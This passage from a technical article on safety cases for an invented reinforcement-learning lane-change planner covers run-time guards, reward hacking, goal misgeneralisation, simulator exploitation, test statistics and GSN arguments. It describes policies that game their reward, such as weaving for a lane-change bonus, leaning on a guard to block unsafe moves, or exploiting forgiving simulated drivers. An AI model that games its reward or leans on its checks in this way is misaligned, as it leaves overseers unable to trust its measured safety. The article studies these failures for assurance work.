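*Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) shows how sharing perception with the planner can limit a guard. It adds two safety components to a camera-based planner. On the validation set, 45 scenes still ended in an incident, and the car left the road in 38 of them. The paper attributes this kind of failure to road edges missing from the planner's own map.

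Other hazards fall outside the guard's rules. If the invented planner weaves between lanes, an RSS guard will allow each lane change as long as the gap is long enough. It will also let the car wait indefinitely behind a broken-down lorry. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues found a related limit when their policy planned a route into the oncoming lane. The guard could stop the car but couldn't supply a better route.

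### Policies that come to rely on the guard

A team has to decide whether to keep the guard active during training. Oh and colleagues prove that doing so need not reduce performance. If a perfect guard replaces only unsafe actions, a policy that is optimal with the guard in place receives as much reward as the best policy that is safe without it. The result holds only if the car uses the same guard as in training.

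In their set-up, the policy receives the reward for the action that the guard carries out, so proposing a dangerous action does not reduce its reward. For the invented planner, a perfect guard would prevent every collision that an unsafe lane change could cause, so the policy would learn the same lane-changing behaviour whether the collision weight was 50 or 50,000. It could even propose "move left" every second and rely on the guard to block the move until it was safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because the policy can learn its task without also learning to avoid danger.

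A policy that never experiences the consequences of a bad lane change during training, because a guard blocks it, does not learn to avoid one. This is a weakness when the guard is imperfect, because the policy may attempt a bad lane change that the guard misses. One of the guards that Oh and colleagues tested used a neural network to assess safety, and it let some violations through.

If the team trains the policy without the guard, the policy may keep proposing actions that the guard rejects, and control of the car then alternates between the policy and the guard. The team could penalise each rejected action during training, but this would add a reward term whose weight they would also have to justify.

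### Claims about the reward that are still necessary

Suppose the planner's guard misses one dangerous lane change in 1,000. If the policy proposes a dangerous lane change once in every 10,000 drives, the two together fail once in ten million drives, which was the team's target. If the policy relies on the guard and proposes one in every ten drives, they fail once in 10,000 drives. If the guard misses half of the policy's dangerous proposals because both use the same camera, they fail once in 20,000 drives, even when the policy makes such a proposal only once in every 10,000.

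With an independent guard that fully covers the hazard of moving into occupied space, the team no longer has to derive the collision weight from an acceptable crash rate for that hazard. It still has to support several claims that involve the reward:

- **The policy rarely needs the guard.** The team can let the guard record its objections without acting on them, and count them. The lane-change bonus and the low collision weight both make a high count more likely.
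- **The reward does not encourage hazards outside the guard's rules.** For the planner, these include weaving and waiting in a blocked lane.
- **The policy gains nothing by provoking the guard.** A reviewer can compare the return of a drive full of rejected proposals with that of a similar drive without any.
- **The records identify the guard used in training.** If the team later changes a threshold in the guard, the policy may have learned to rely on the old one.

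The reward can also affect how severe a crash is when the guard fails. In simulation, Huang and colleagues reduced the average collision speed to 1.75 km/h, from 10.09 km/h for the best earlier method that took its reward from a vision-language model. When Yan and colleagues removed the reward machine from their system but kept the check on each action, the share of collision-free drives with forced cut-ins fell from 92.9 to 87.1 per cent.

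## Testing the driving policy that the reward produced

A reward function can pass its review and still produce an unsafe policy. The policy may exploit a flaw that the reviewer missed, learn a goal that matches the reward only in the training traffic, or depend on simulated drivers who are more forgiving than real ones. A run-time guard catches some of these faults, but the team still has to test the policy itself, with enough drives to support the safety case's claims.

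### Reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares two reward functions. The true reward ranks every policy as the designers would, and the proxy is the function that training actually uses. If J is a policy's expected return, the pair is hackable when there are two policies, π and π′, such that

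J(π) > J(π′) under the true reward, but J(π) < J(π′) under the proxy

One such pair of policies is enough. The invented planner's designers prefer a car that keeps its lane on an empty motorway to one that weaves, but the reward function gives the first car 60 points and the weaving car 64.

Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If a proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two outcomes in the opposite order from the owner. If it counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the second.

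These robots either clean a room or don't. If policies can choose actions at random, omissions from the proxy reward are no longer harmless. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and small changes to the policy can shift those frequencies in any direction. Unless the two returns increase in the same directions or one is constant, some small change raises one and lowers the other. The result also holds among policies that are already close to the best proxy score, so better training does not avoid the problem.

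For a finite set of policies, though, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small technical condition that the original proof had overlooked.) But a team choosing among five finished policies would still have to show that its own proxy is useful and unhackable, which would require comparing the policies by some other measure.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and uses a strict definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls that definition clearly too restrictive and argues that a definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. Skalse and colleagues concede that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking, so the result doesn't predict that the planner will misbehave. But it does mean that the team can't argue that a higher score means a safer policy. Skalse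 and colleagues recommend validating policies trained on learned rewards before deployment.

Reward hacking also happens in practice. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) trained a policy on a simulated four-lane motorway. Their first reward for speed was too large, so the car accelerated constantly and soon crashed. After they reduced it, the car learned to change lanes to avoid collisions, but it kept switching between two or three lanes when the lanes beside it were empty. They stopped this by adding a reward of 0.3 per step for staying in the right-hand lane. Unlike the planner's reward, theirs has no bonus for lane changes, so a reviewer might not have expected the weaving.

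Wasif and colleagues found the opposite fault in their simulated car, which learned to stand still or barely move when its rewards consisted only of penalties.

Countermeasures against reward hacking help only partly. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five algorithms. Their countermeasures cut the frequency of hacking by up to 54.6 per cent under controlled conditions.

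A good test result halfway through training is weak evidence of how the final policy will perform. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which true performance rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A result also does not carry over to another training run with the same reward. In *CaRL* (2025), a simple driving reward did poorly with 256 samples per training update, but with 1,024 it beat a more complex reward.

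### Goal misgeneralisation

A policy can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes this from a loss of skill. A policy with a misgeneralised goal still drives competently in unfamiliar conditions, but towards the wrong end.

Suppose the left lane is always faster in the planner's training traffic. A policy that moves to the faster lane then earns the same reward as one that always moves left, and testing in that traffic can't distinguish them. On a motorway where roadworks have slowed the left lane, the policy that always moves left would move into the slower traffic.

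More varied training can reduce the problem, according to the 2021 work, but random variation may not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports misgeneralised goals in simple grid worlds even when the training environments varied at random. Policies did better when training concentrated on the environments where they fell furthest short of the best possible return, though this did not always produce the ideal policy.

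Earlier stages of training can still affect an agent's choices after the reward changes. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs. The agents chose consistently enough that one score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for checking. Agents trained on one object and then another still tended to choose objects with features of the first, even if the second stage no longer rewarded those features.

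This matters for the planner because one way to deal with the lane-change bonus was to phase it out before training ends. The final reward function would then no longer contain the bonus, but the policy might keep making unnecessary lane changes. A maze is much simpler than a motorway, so the result is only a reason to test for this behaviour.

### From the simulator to the road

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same kind of definition to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in simulation but lower in reality, under the same reward. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies, so a perfect reward would not solve the problem. Restricting the choice to a finite set of policies nearly always makes the problem avoidable for rewards, but not necessarily for simulators.

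The planner's policy could learn to cut in because simulated drivers always brake in time, and then do the same on a real road where some drivers are looking at their phones. Simulated vehicles have limits too. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes accurately modeling every effect in a real vehicle's dynamics as infeasible.

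*Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested how policies trained with model-scored rewards perform outside the simulator. The study first made the simulation more realistic in steps. With perfect information about its surroundings, the DriveVLM-RL policy completed 57 per cent of its test drives. This fell to 37 per cent when the policy had to control the car through an interface that a real vehicle could use, and to 27 per cent when its view came from a single camera.

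Reporting only the share of drives with a collision can hide such a loss. For another policy in the same work, that share fell from 85 to 33 per cent in training over these steps. But the average distance also fell, from 320 metres to 72, and collisions per kilometre rose from 11.3 to 25.7. A test report should therefore give collisions per kilometre as well as per drive.

Huang, Wan and colleagues then installed two policies, VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL, in an electric Ford van without further training and limited the van's speed to 15 km/h. VLM-RL's reward only compares single images with descriptions of a clear road and a collision, while DriveVLM-RL's also uses descriptions of specific dangers. Each policy had 20 trials in each situation.

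| Situation | Successes, DriveVLM-RL | Successes, VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 18 | 14 |
| Passing a stationary obstacle | 16 | 5 |
| Stopping at a stop sign | 15 | 2 |

The safety driver had to intervene in 16 of VLM-RL's 20 stop-sign trials and in four of DriveVLM-RL's. Little of this difference had appeared in the most realistic simulation, where DriveVLM-RL succeeded in eight of 30 drives and VLM-RL in six, and no drive ended in a stop-sign violation. The road trials took place on one day in one city, and even 18 successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate from about 68 to 99 per cent.

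### The AMLAS-RL demonstration

The wheeled-robot demonstration by Imrie and colleagues covers the whole path from safety requirements to independent tests, in simulation. The robot has to reach a goal before its energy runs out after 250 steps. The goal, eight unsafe zones and one obstacle lie at random positions, and 48 range readings tell the robot where they are. There are three safety requirements:

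- The robot reaches the goal with energy left on at least 60 per cent of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 steps of a mission in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle on no more than 10 per cent of missions.

Apart from the sign error in the printed formula, the reward function rewards progress towards the goal and penalises unsafe zones and collisions. The training plan was initially for 500 episodes. The development team then ran 1,000 internal trials with random positions.

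A separate verification team wrote its own plan, which the developers could not see. It ran 500 general trials with random positions and 250 targeted trials in which the robot started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also ran 5,000 trials to build a simplified probabilistic model that tracks only the robot's mission state, its remaining energy and its distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The program PRISM then used this model to calculate the robot's chances of success and collision.

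| Result | Internal trials | General trials | Targeted trials | Model check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the general trials and the model check are consistent with the requirements, but that the robot fails the first two when it starts near the obstacle. They recommend revisiting the training and test plans. On this evidence the robot would not go into service, so the process achieved its most important aim. However, the statistics don't fully support their conclusion.

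For a success rate p in n trials, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the general trials, p is 0.608 and n is 500, which gives an interval from about 56.5 to 65.1 per cent. The true rate could easily be below 60 per cent, so the trials don't show that the robot meets the requirement. The 1,000 internal trials don't show it either, because their interval runs from 57.2 to 63.2 per cent. If the true rate is 60.8 per cent, the team would need about 14,000 trials to raise the lower end of the interval to 60 per cent.

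The model check is less exact than it looks. PRISM calculates precisely, but it uses a simplified model and transition probabilities that the team estimated from 5,000 trials, and both introduce error. Even if the team had just counted successes in those trials and found 60.4 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 59.0 to 61.8 per cent.

The targeted trials also leave open whether the policy meets the requirement for reaching the goal. Their interval runs from 51.5 to 63.7 per cent, which includes the required 60 per cent, so they don't prove that the policy falls short. But the developer has to prove that it meets the requirement, so an assessor should treat the requirement as unproven in both sets of trials.

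The average time in unsafe zones can be below the 20-step limit even if some missions exceed it. For example, if 80% of missions spent 5 steps in the zones and 20% spent 57.5, the average would be 15.5. The verification team should have counted the missions that spent more than 20 steps there. The clearest failure in the demonstration was in the targeted trials, which averaged 23.48 steps, so some of those missions must have exceeded the limit.

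The result for collisions is the best supported. The general trials give an interval of about 3.4 to 7.4 per cent for the collision rate, well below the limit of 10 per cent. Near the obstacle, the interval reaches 10.9 per cent, so the trials don't show that the requirement is met there. The internal figure can't be exactly right as printed, because 7.56 per cent of 1,000 trials would be 75.6 collisions.

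Internal trials ended at the goal, in a collision or with an empty battery. The first two outcomes account for about 68 per cent of trials, so the robot must have run out of energy on the other 32 per cent. An assessor could also ask why this happened. The printed reward has no term for energy or time, and that omission is a reasonable place to start looking for the cause.

### How many drives the planner needs

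The robot's requirements allow frequent failures, so a few thousand trials can say something useful about them. The invented planner's target is one crash in ten million drives. If the true crash rate is p, the chance of n drives without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence, which is about

p = 3/n

To show that the policy crashes in fewer than one in ten million one-minute drives, the team needs about 30 million drives without a crash, or 500,000 hours. A single crash raises the requirement to about 47 million drives.

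At 30 m/s, 30 million drives would take 500,000 hours and cover 54 million kilometres. A hundred test cars that each drove 100,000 kilometres a year would need more than five years to cover that distance. The self-play simulator that Rowe and colleagues used ran at 50,000 vehicle steps a second. At that speed, with steps of a tenth of a second, simulating the drives would take about 100 hours for the planner's car alone and about three months with 20 other vehicles around it. Computing time is therefore a smaller obstacle than showing that the simulated crashes are evidence about crashes on the road.

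The calculation assumes that drives are independent, that the crash rate stays constant and that the test drives resemble those of future customers. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, accept such assumptions as a useful approximation but point out that changes to software or surroundings can make them false. Ten thousand drives on the same stretch of motorway with slightly different traffic give less evidence than ten thousand independent drives would.

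The team also has to run the final test on new drives. Suppose 80 candidate policies each crash once in 1,000 drives on average, and the team tries each on 1,000 drives. About 29 will finish without a crash by luck. If the team picks one of these and presents the same 1,000 drives as evidence, the policy will look safer than it is.

Bayesian methods can reduce the number of drives needed by using what the team already knows. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few prior beliefs that the team can justify, and calculates the lowest confidence consistent with them. A team with a long record of similar planners might gain a lot from this, but a new reward function from a language model gives little basis for a favourable prior.

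The records must be detailed enough to support the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail by blocking a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one. If a log of 50,000 decisions records four failures but not their type, nobody knows how many were dangerous. They show that even a deliberately cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. Identifying the type can be difficult because, once a monitor has intervened, the team has to reconstruct in simulation what would have happened otherwise.

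### Scenario-based and rare-event testing

Most random motorway drives are uneventful, so developers prefer to test chosen scenarios. Zhao and colleagues show how such tests can still yield an overall failure rate:

overall rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

Here f is how often each type of scenario occurs on the road, and p is how often the policy fails in it. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard just after a lane change on one drive in 10,000. To keep crashes from this scenario below one in ten million drives, the policy must fail in fewer than one in 1,000 of these events. Running 3,000 tests without a failure would show that it does.

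The reduction in testing depends on knowing how often the sudden braking happens. If it really happens on one drive in 1,000, the same tests support a limit only a tenth as strict. The sum must also include everything else that happens on the road. Ordinary driving makes up nearly all drives, so without a separate argument that the policy doesn't crash there, the team again needs 30 million test drives. Test coverage doesn't replace that argument because, as Zhao and colleagues stress, a team can cover every category on its list and still not know the remaining risk.

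In importance sampling, a related method, the team makes dangerous events more common in the simulator than on the road and gives each resulting crash a smaller weight. If sudden braking occurs on one drive in 100 in the simulator but one in 10,000 on the road, a crash in such a drive counts as a hundredth of a crash. This method also requires knowing how often the events occur on the road.

Whether scenario tests or random drives are better at finding a fault depends on how often the situation that triggers it occurs in normal driving. Suppose the planner fails in 1 per cent of encounters with fast motorcycles, which it meets on one drive in 10,000. Ten thousand random drives have about a 1 per cent chance of exposing the fault. If the team instead spreads 10,000 tests evenly over 20 types of scenario, one of which is fast motorcycles, that type gets 500 tests and the chance is over 99 per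 cent. But if the fault is in a manoeuvre that occurs on half of all drives, the random drives test it 5,000 times and the scenario tests only 500 times.

Finding many faults doesn't necessarily make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

Adversarial training can search for dangerous scenarios automatically. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a second policy to control the surrounding cars and make the tested car crash. It earned 1 point if only the tested car collided and 0.5 if both did, and lost 1 if only its own car collided. This reward function has a loophole of its own, since the second policy can earn half a point by ramming the tested car. Engineers would have to separate the crashes that a better driving policy could have avoided from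 those it couldn't. The crashes also don't show how often real drivers behave this way.

### Simulator credibility

A simulated crash rate supports a claim about the road only if the simulator is close enough to reality. Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check in which the team estimates the failure rate on the road and in the simulator, and accepts the simulator if the two estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance with a chosen confidence.

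In their example, a failure is a near miss, and the team needs 95 per cent confidence that the failure rates on the road and in the simulator differ by no more than 2 percentage points. The road test has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios (3.4 per cent) and the simulator has 45 in 2,000 (2.25 per cent), which gives only 83 per cent confidence. Running 4,000 simulated scenarios raises this to 91 per cent, which is still too low, so the team improves the simulator. The new version has 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9 per cent) and just passes. A run of 50,000 scenarios then puts the simulated near-miss rate between about 2.7 and 3.0 per cent.

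That narrow range applies only to the simulator. The rate on the road could still differ from the simulated rate by as much as the tolerance of 2 points, which is more than half of the rate itself. The check does not work for crashes, because 500 road scenarios would almost certainly contain none, so any simulator without crashes would pass. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and that similar rates can come from quite different failures. They want to combine the statistics with evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models.

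The simulator's model of following drivers matters most for the planner, because the policy may have learned to rely on their braking. The team could compare simulated reaction times and braking rates with recordings from real motorways, then repeat the tests with slower and less attentive drivers. If the crash rate rises steeply, the safety case depends on an assumption about other drivers. Testing the policy in a second simulator with different traffic models would also help show whether it exploits quirks of the first.

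A policy that does something physically impossible, such as driving through a crash barrier, may be exploiting a simulator fault rather than a loophole in the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests checking whether a simple scripted policy can reproduce the behaviour. If a script that only steers left can also pass through the barrier, the team should repair the simulator before changing the reward.

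Testing a policy on recorded road data avoids the need for simulated traffic, but the policy's decisions don't change the images that come next. Before their road trials, Huang, Wan and colleagues replayed camera recordings to the DriveVLM-RL policy. In the stop-sign recording, the policy's requested speed averaged 32.4 km/h when the road was clear and 30.0 km/h when the system had detected a hazard. The policy went on to succeed in 15 of the 20 stop-sign trials, although an engineer might have concluded from the replay that it would not stop for a pedestrian.

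### Tests written without sight of the reward

A tester who works from the reward function is likely to repeat its omissions. None of the five terms in the planner's reward covers the vehicle behind, so a test plan based on them would not measure that vehicle's braking. People who have seen the safety requirements and the description of the road, but not the reward, should therefore write some of the tests.

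Other tests are better when the people writing them know the reward's thresholds and loopholes. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a robot that scores well but always drives in reverse, which could damage its load. A requirement that the robot reach its goal would not expose this. The planner's team could divide the work as follows.

| Test | Has the tester seen the reward? | Possible finding |
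|---|---|---|
| Measure the following vehicle's braking at every lane change | No | The policy forces other drivers to brake |
| Make the left lane slower than the right | No | The policy learned to move left, not to the faster lane |
| Drive for ten minutes on an empty motorway and count lane changes | Yes | The policy weaves to collect the bonus |
| Brake hard ahead when the gap is 1.1 seconds | Yes | The policy keeps just outside the penalty, too close to stop |
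| Drive in a slow queue for five minutes | Yes | The policy takes risks to escape the repeated penalty |

The vehicle's behavior should determine whether the policy passes each of the five tests. The return is still worth recording beside each result. If one policy has a higher return than another but makes following drivers brake harder, the team has found the kind of reversal that Skalse and colleagues define.

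The developers must not use the verification tests to choose between candidates or include the results in the generator's prompts. Once the developers have corrected the reward in response to a reported failure, they know the test that exposed it, so the verification team needs to write new tests for the next policy.

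## Writing the argument and keeping it valid after changes

The team developing the invented planner has a hazard analysis, a review of the reward, a guard and several sets of test results. It has to explain how these support a claim about the car. Safety engineers often draw this explanation as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network, publishes the rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

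GSN has six basic elements:

- **Goal:** a claim, written as a sentence that can be true or false.
- **Strategy:** an explanation of how smaller claims support a larger one.
- **Solution:** a reference to evidence, such as a test report.
- **Context:** a definition, or a limit on where the claim applies.
- **Assumption:** a statement that the team deliberately leaves unsupported.
- **Justification:** the reason for choosing a particular claim or strategy.

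In GSN, arrows link each claim to whatever supports it, and no claim may support itself, even indirectly. SCSC points out that drawing an argument this way does not make it true.

The top claim about the planner is "The car's lane changes do not create an unreasonable risk of collision on motorways." A context element sets the limit on this risk at one crash in ten million one-minute drives. The team could support this claim in two ways.

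### An argument that rests on the reward

The shorter argument supports its top claim with two subclaims. The first is "The reward function is safe", and its evidence is the trace table, the hazard analysis and the independent review. The second is "The policy has learned to maximise the reward", and its evidence is the training curves. The context is the exact version of the reward code, and the team assumes that simulated traffic behaves like real traffic.

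A "safe" reward function is presumably one whose highest-scoring policy drives safely, since the function itself can't injure anyone. The planner's reward function isn't safe in this sense, because it favours weaving on an empty motorway and scores a 14 per cent chance of a crash higher than staying behind a lorry.

Even with a repaired reward, the argument would fail, because the training curves are weak evidence about crashes. With the present weights, a policy that always overtakes immediately averages 59.92 points instead of 60 if it crashes halfway through one drive in 1,000. That difference is too small to notice on a training curve, but the crash rate is 10,000 times the target. A much larger collision weight would make crashes at that rate visible, but crashes at the target rate would still be too rare to show.

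The argument can also become circular. A team might cite the policy's high return as evidence that the reward is good, then cite the reward's quality as the reason to trust a high return. Under GSN, a claim may not support itself, but a reader may miss the circularity in a long document.

### An argument that rests on the guard and the tested policy

The strategy in the stronger argument is that a dangerous lane change needs two failures: the policy proposes it and the guard lets it through. All the figures are invented.

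| Claim | Context and assumptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The guard lets through at most one dangerous lane change in 1,000 | Context: the gap formula and its constants. Assumption: nothing approaches from behind at more than 50 m/s | Proof that the code matches the formula; staged dangerous lane changes; analysis of faults that could affect both guard and policy |
| The policy proposes a dangerous lane change on at most one drive in 10,000 | Context: the exact policy file and simulator version. Assumption: simulated drivers brake like real ones | Independent tests on new drives; a log of the guard's objections |
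| The policy meets its safety requirements on hazards outside the guard's rules | Context: the list of those hazards, including weaving and blocked lanes | A separate test for each hazard |
| The policy tests cover every hazard that the team has traced to the reward | Context: the reward code, discount factor, step length and end conditions. Assumption: the search records are complete | Trace table, hazard analysis, independent review and the generator's tool confidence report |

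The first two limits together just meet the target. The team cautiously counts every dangerous lane change that gets through as a crash, although other drivers would often brake in time.

The split appears to save a lot of testing. For 95 per cent confidence in the combined figure, the team can aim for 97.5 per cent in each part. That takes about 37,000 drives without a dangerous proposal and about 3,700 staged dangerous lane changes without a miss, whereas testing the whole system together would take 30 million drives.

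However, the guard has to catch this particular policy's mistakes, which may differ from the staged ones. If the policy makes one such mistake in 10,000 drives, collecting 3,700 of them would take 37 million drives. The saving therefore depends on showing that the staged lane changes are at least as hard for the guard to catch as the policy's own mistakes.

The claim about the reward has a supporting role. GSN lets a team attach a separate confidence argument to any arrow and mark the point with a small black square. The planner's team attaches the reward claim to the arrow between the policy tests and the policy claims, as a reason to believe that the tests covered the right situations.

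If someone later finds a flaw in the reward that the reviewers missed, the claim "The reward function is safe" is false, and the argument that rests on it no longer supports its top claim. In the argument that rests on test results, the results are still true, but the tests may have left out a hazard, so the team adds a test for it. SCSC gives a similar example, where an argument that loses one supporting claim is weaker but still valid. Engineers have to judge how much support remains in each case.

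### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason why part of an argument might be wrong. In SCSC's notation standard, it can be a counter-claim with its own argument (a rebuttal) or contrary evidence (undercutting). In the diagram, the team draws a dashed arrow from the defeater to the part it challenges and puts a cross through anything it defeats.

| Defeater | What it challenges | Answer | Doubt that remains |
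|---|---|---|---|
| Spray blinds a camera that the policy and the guard share | Multiplying the two failure rates | Give the guard its own radar and repeat the staged tests with the camera covered | Both still use the same estimate of the car's position |
| Real drivers brake later than simulated ones | The use of simulated tests as evidence about the road | Compare with motorway recordings and test with slower drivers | Drivers who never brake are too rare in the recordings to measure |
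| A motorcycle approaches at more than 50 m/s | The guard's assumption about speed | Measure speeds on the motorways where the car will drive | A few motorcycles will be faster |
| The policy relies on the guard | The limit on dangerous proposals | Count the guard's objections | Little, while the count stays within the limit |
| The reward favours cutting in over braking | The policy claims | Test what the car does when traffic ahead slows | The policy may cut in only in situations that the tests leave out |
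| The reviewers overlooked a flaw in the reward | The coverage of the tests | Use tests by people who have not seen the reward | Some flaws may escape both groups |

The team has to attach a defeater to the part of the argument that is in doubt. SCSC notes how easily people challenge valid evidence when the real problem is the conclusion drawn from it. The planner did complete its 37,000 simulated drives, but the results may not apply to real motorways. The dashed arrow should therefore point to the link between the test report and the claim it supports, not to the report itself.

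An assessor can challenge the team's answer to a defeater. The team might answer the doubt about late braking by showing that simulated and recorded drivers react equally fast on average. The assessor could object that the slowest drivers matter most and that an average hides them. The original defeater would then remain unresolved until the team compared the slowest drivers too.

The team can sometimes quantify residual doubt. Suppose motorcycles faster than 50 m/s appear on one drive in a million, and the car pulls out in front of one in a hundred of them. That adds one crash in 100 million drives, a tenth of the target. The limits on the guard and the policy already use up the whole target, so the team has to tighten one of them by a tenth to stay within it.

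Some engineers measure confidence by the share of defeaters they have eliminated, an approach called Baconian probability that Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) describe in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*. The share is useful for tracking progress, but eliminating five of the planner's six defeaters would not make the argument 83 per cent certain. The remaining defeater might be the shared camera, which could matter more than the other five. The team could also raise the share by splitting one easily eliminated defeater into three.

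### Published arguments for reinforcement learning

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) presents a GSN argument for a system that keeps learning in service. Four claims support the top claim that the system is acceptably safe: it is in a safe configuration, it can change its behaviour safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state, and that state is safe. The planner's policy stops learning before release, so the claim about changing behaviour would apply only to software updates. The claims about the fail-safe state fit the planner better, since the guard needs a safe fallback when the car is halfway across a lane line.

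Bragg and Habli treat the choice of reward as one of seven open challenges. An overly protective reward leaves little benefit from reinforcement learning, and an overly liberal one increases the risk. They do not cover the supporting evidence, so a team can use their outline of the safety argument but has to find the evidence itself.

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) has six stages, running from the scope of the safety claim through requirements, data, training and verification to deployment. Each stage ends when the team fills in an argument pattern, a template with gaps for facts about the particular system. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous. Copying the AMLAS data pattern unchanged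 would be an example, because the pattern is for supervised learning and the planner has no labelled dataset.

Imrie and colleagues have not yet settled how the training stage of AMLAS-RL, where the team designs the reward, overlaps with the data stage. They also describe a complete safety case for a reinforcement-learning component on the Quanser QCar, a small research vehicle. Its developers used only three AMLAS stages, and only after the component existed. A safety case written that late can expose a bad reward but can't prevent one. Sivakumar, who also led the QCar work, argues in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) that gaps in the literature on safety cases hinder good practice.

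*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC, 2022, document SCSC-153B) lists objectives instead of prescribing an argument. It places the reward among the requirements, because the reward expresses the desired performance, and says that the reward should leave no loopholes. This is closer to treating the reward as a specification than the planner's team would want. But the document helpfully distinguishes a simulator that returns the wrong reward from a reward that encourages the wrong behaviour. If the planner's simulator reported speed in km/h, the team would have to correct the simulator or convert the units. The lane-change bonus works as written, so the team would have to change the reward itself. SCSC concedes that its objectives have a stronger basis in theory than in practice.

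Annex B of ISO/PAS 8800 gives a 14-page example of an argument structure for an AI system. ISO labels the annex informative, so a team may choose another structure. Clause 8 covers the argument's context, the categories of evidence, the role of numerical targets and the evaluation of the result. The team will probably have to write the claim about the reward function without an example to follow.

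Eilers and colleagues build an argument around a monitor for a reinforcement-learning agent. They train several agents and compare their choices, because disagreement can mean that the situation is unfamiliar. It can also mean that several choices are equally good, so the method subtracts the disagreement found in the most similar familiar situation. They test the method in a simple grid world. For the planner, such a monitor might detect unusual traffic, but it would not detect a bad reward, because policies trained with the same bonus might all weave.

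*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops patterns for vision-language-action models, which turn images and language into driving actions.

### Criticism of safety cases

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had been in service for 30 years, and preparing the document had become a paperwork exercise. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

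Both criticisms apply to the planner. Its engineers are defending a reward they chose themselves, and the reward search generates hundreds of files they can offer as evidence, whether or not anyone has learned anything from them. Language models could make this worse, because a model that drafts safety cases can produce a fluent argument for almost any claim, including the claim that the reward function is safe.

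Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the organisation's own staff produce them. SCSC recommends looking for counter-arguments while writing, approving and maintaining the case. People who approve a system without a written argument can be just as biased, and their reasoning is harder for others to challenge.

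BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes preparing the same argument in two forms: a GSN version for external auditors, who expect that notation, and a Bayesian belief network for the company's own safety engineers. The network attaches probabilities to claims, so it can show how much doubt each one carries. BlackBerry QNX gives the example of a team that was undoubtedly trained, though perhaps not well. Similarly, minutes can prove that a review of the reward function took place, but not that the review was good.

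A list of defeaters can also become a formality if its writers include only doubts they can answer. The planner's team could ask someone who did not write the argument to write the defeaters, and should be suspicious if none of them leaves any doubt.

### What to repeat after a change

An argument can become false even if nobody edits it, so ISO includes periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument among the activities for vehicles in use. When something changes, the team needs to check whether the change produces a new policy file and whether it affects what the existing evidence means. The following rules are a proposal for the planner, not requirements from a standard.

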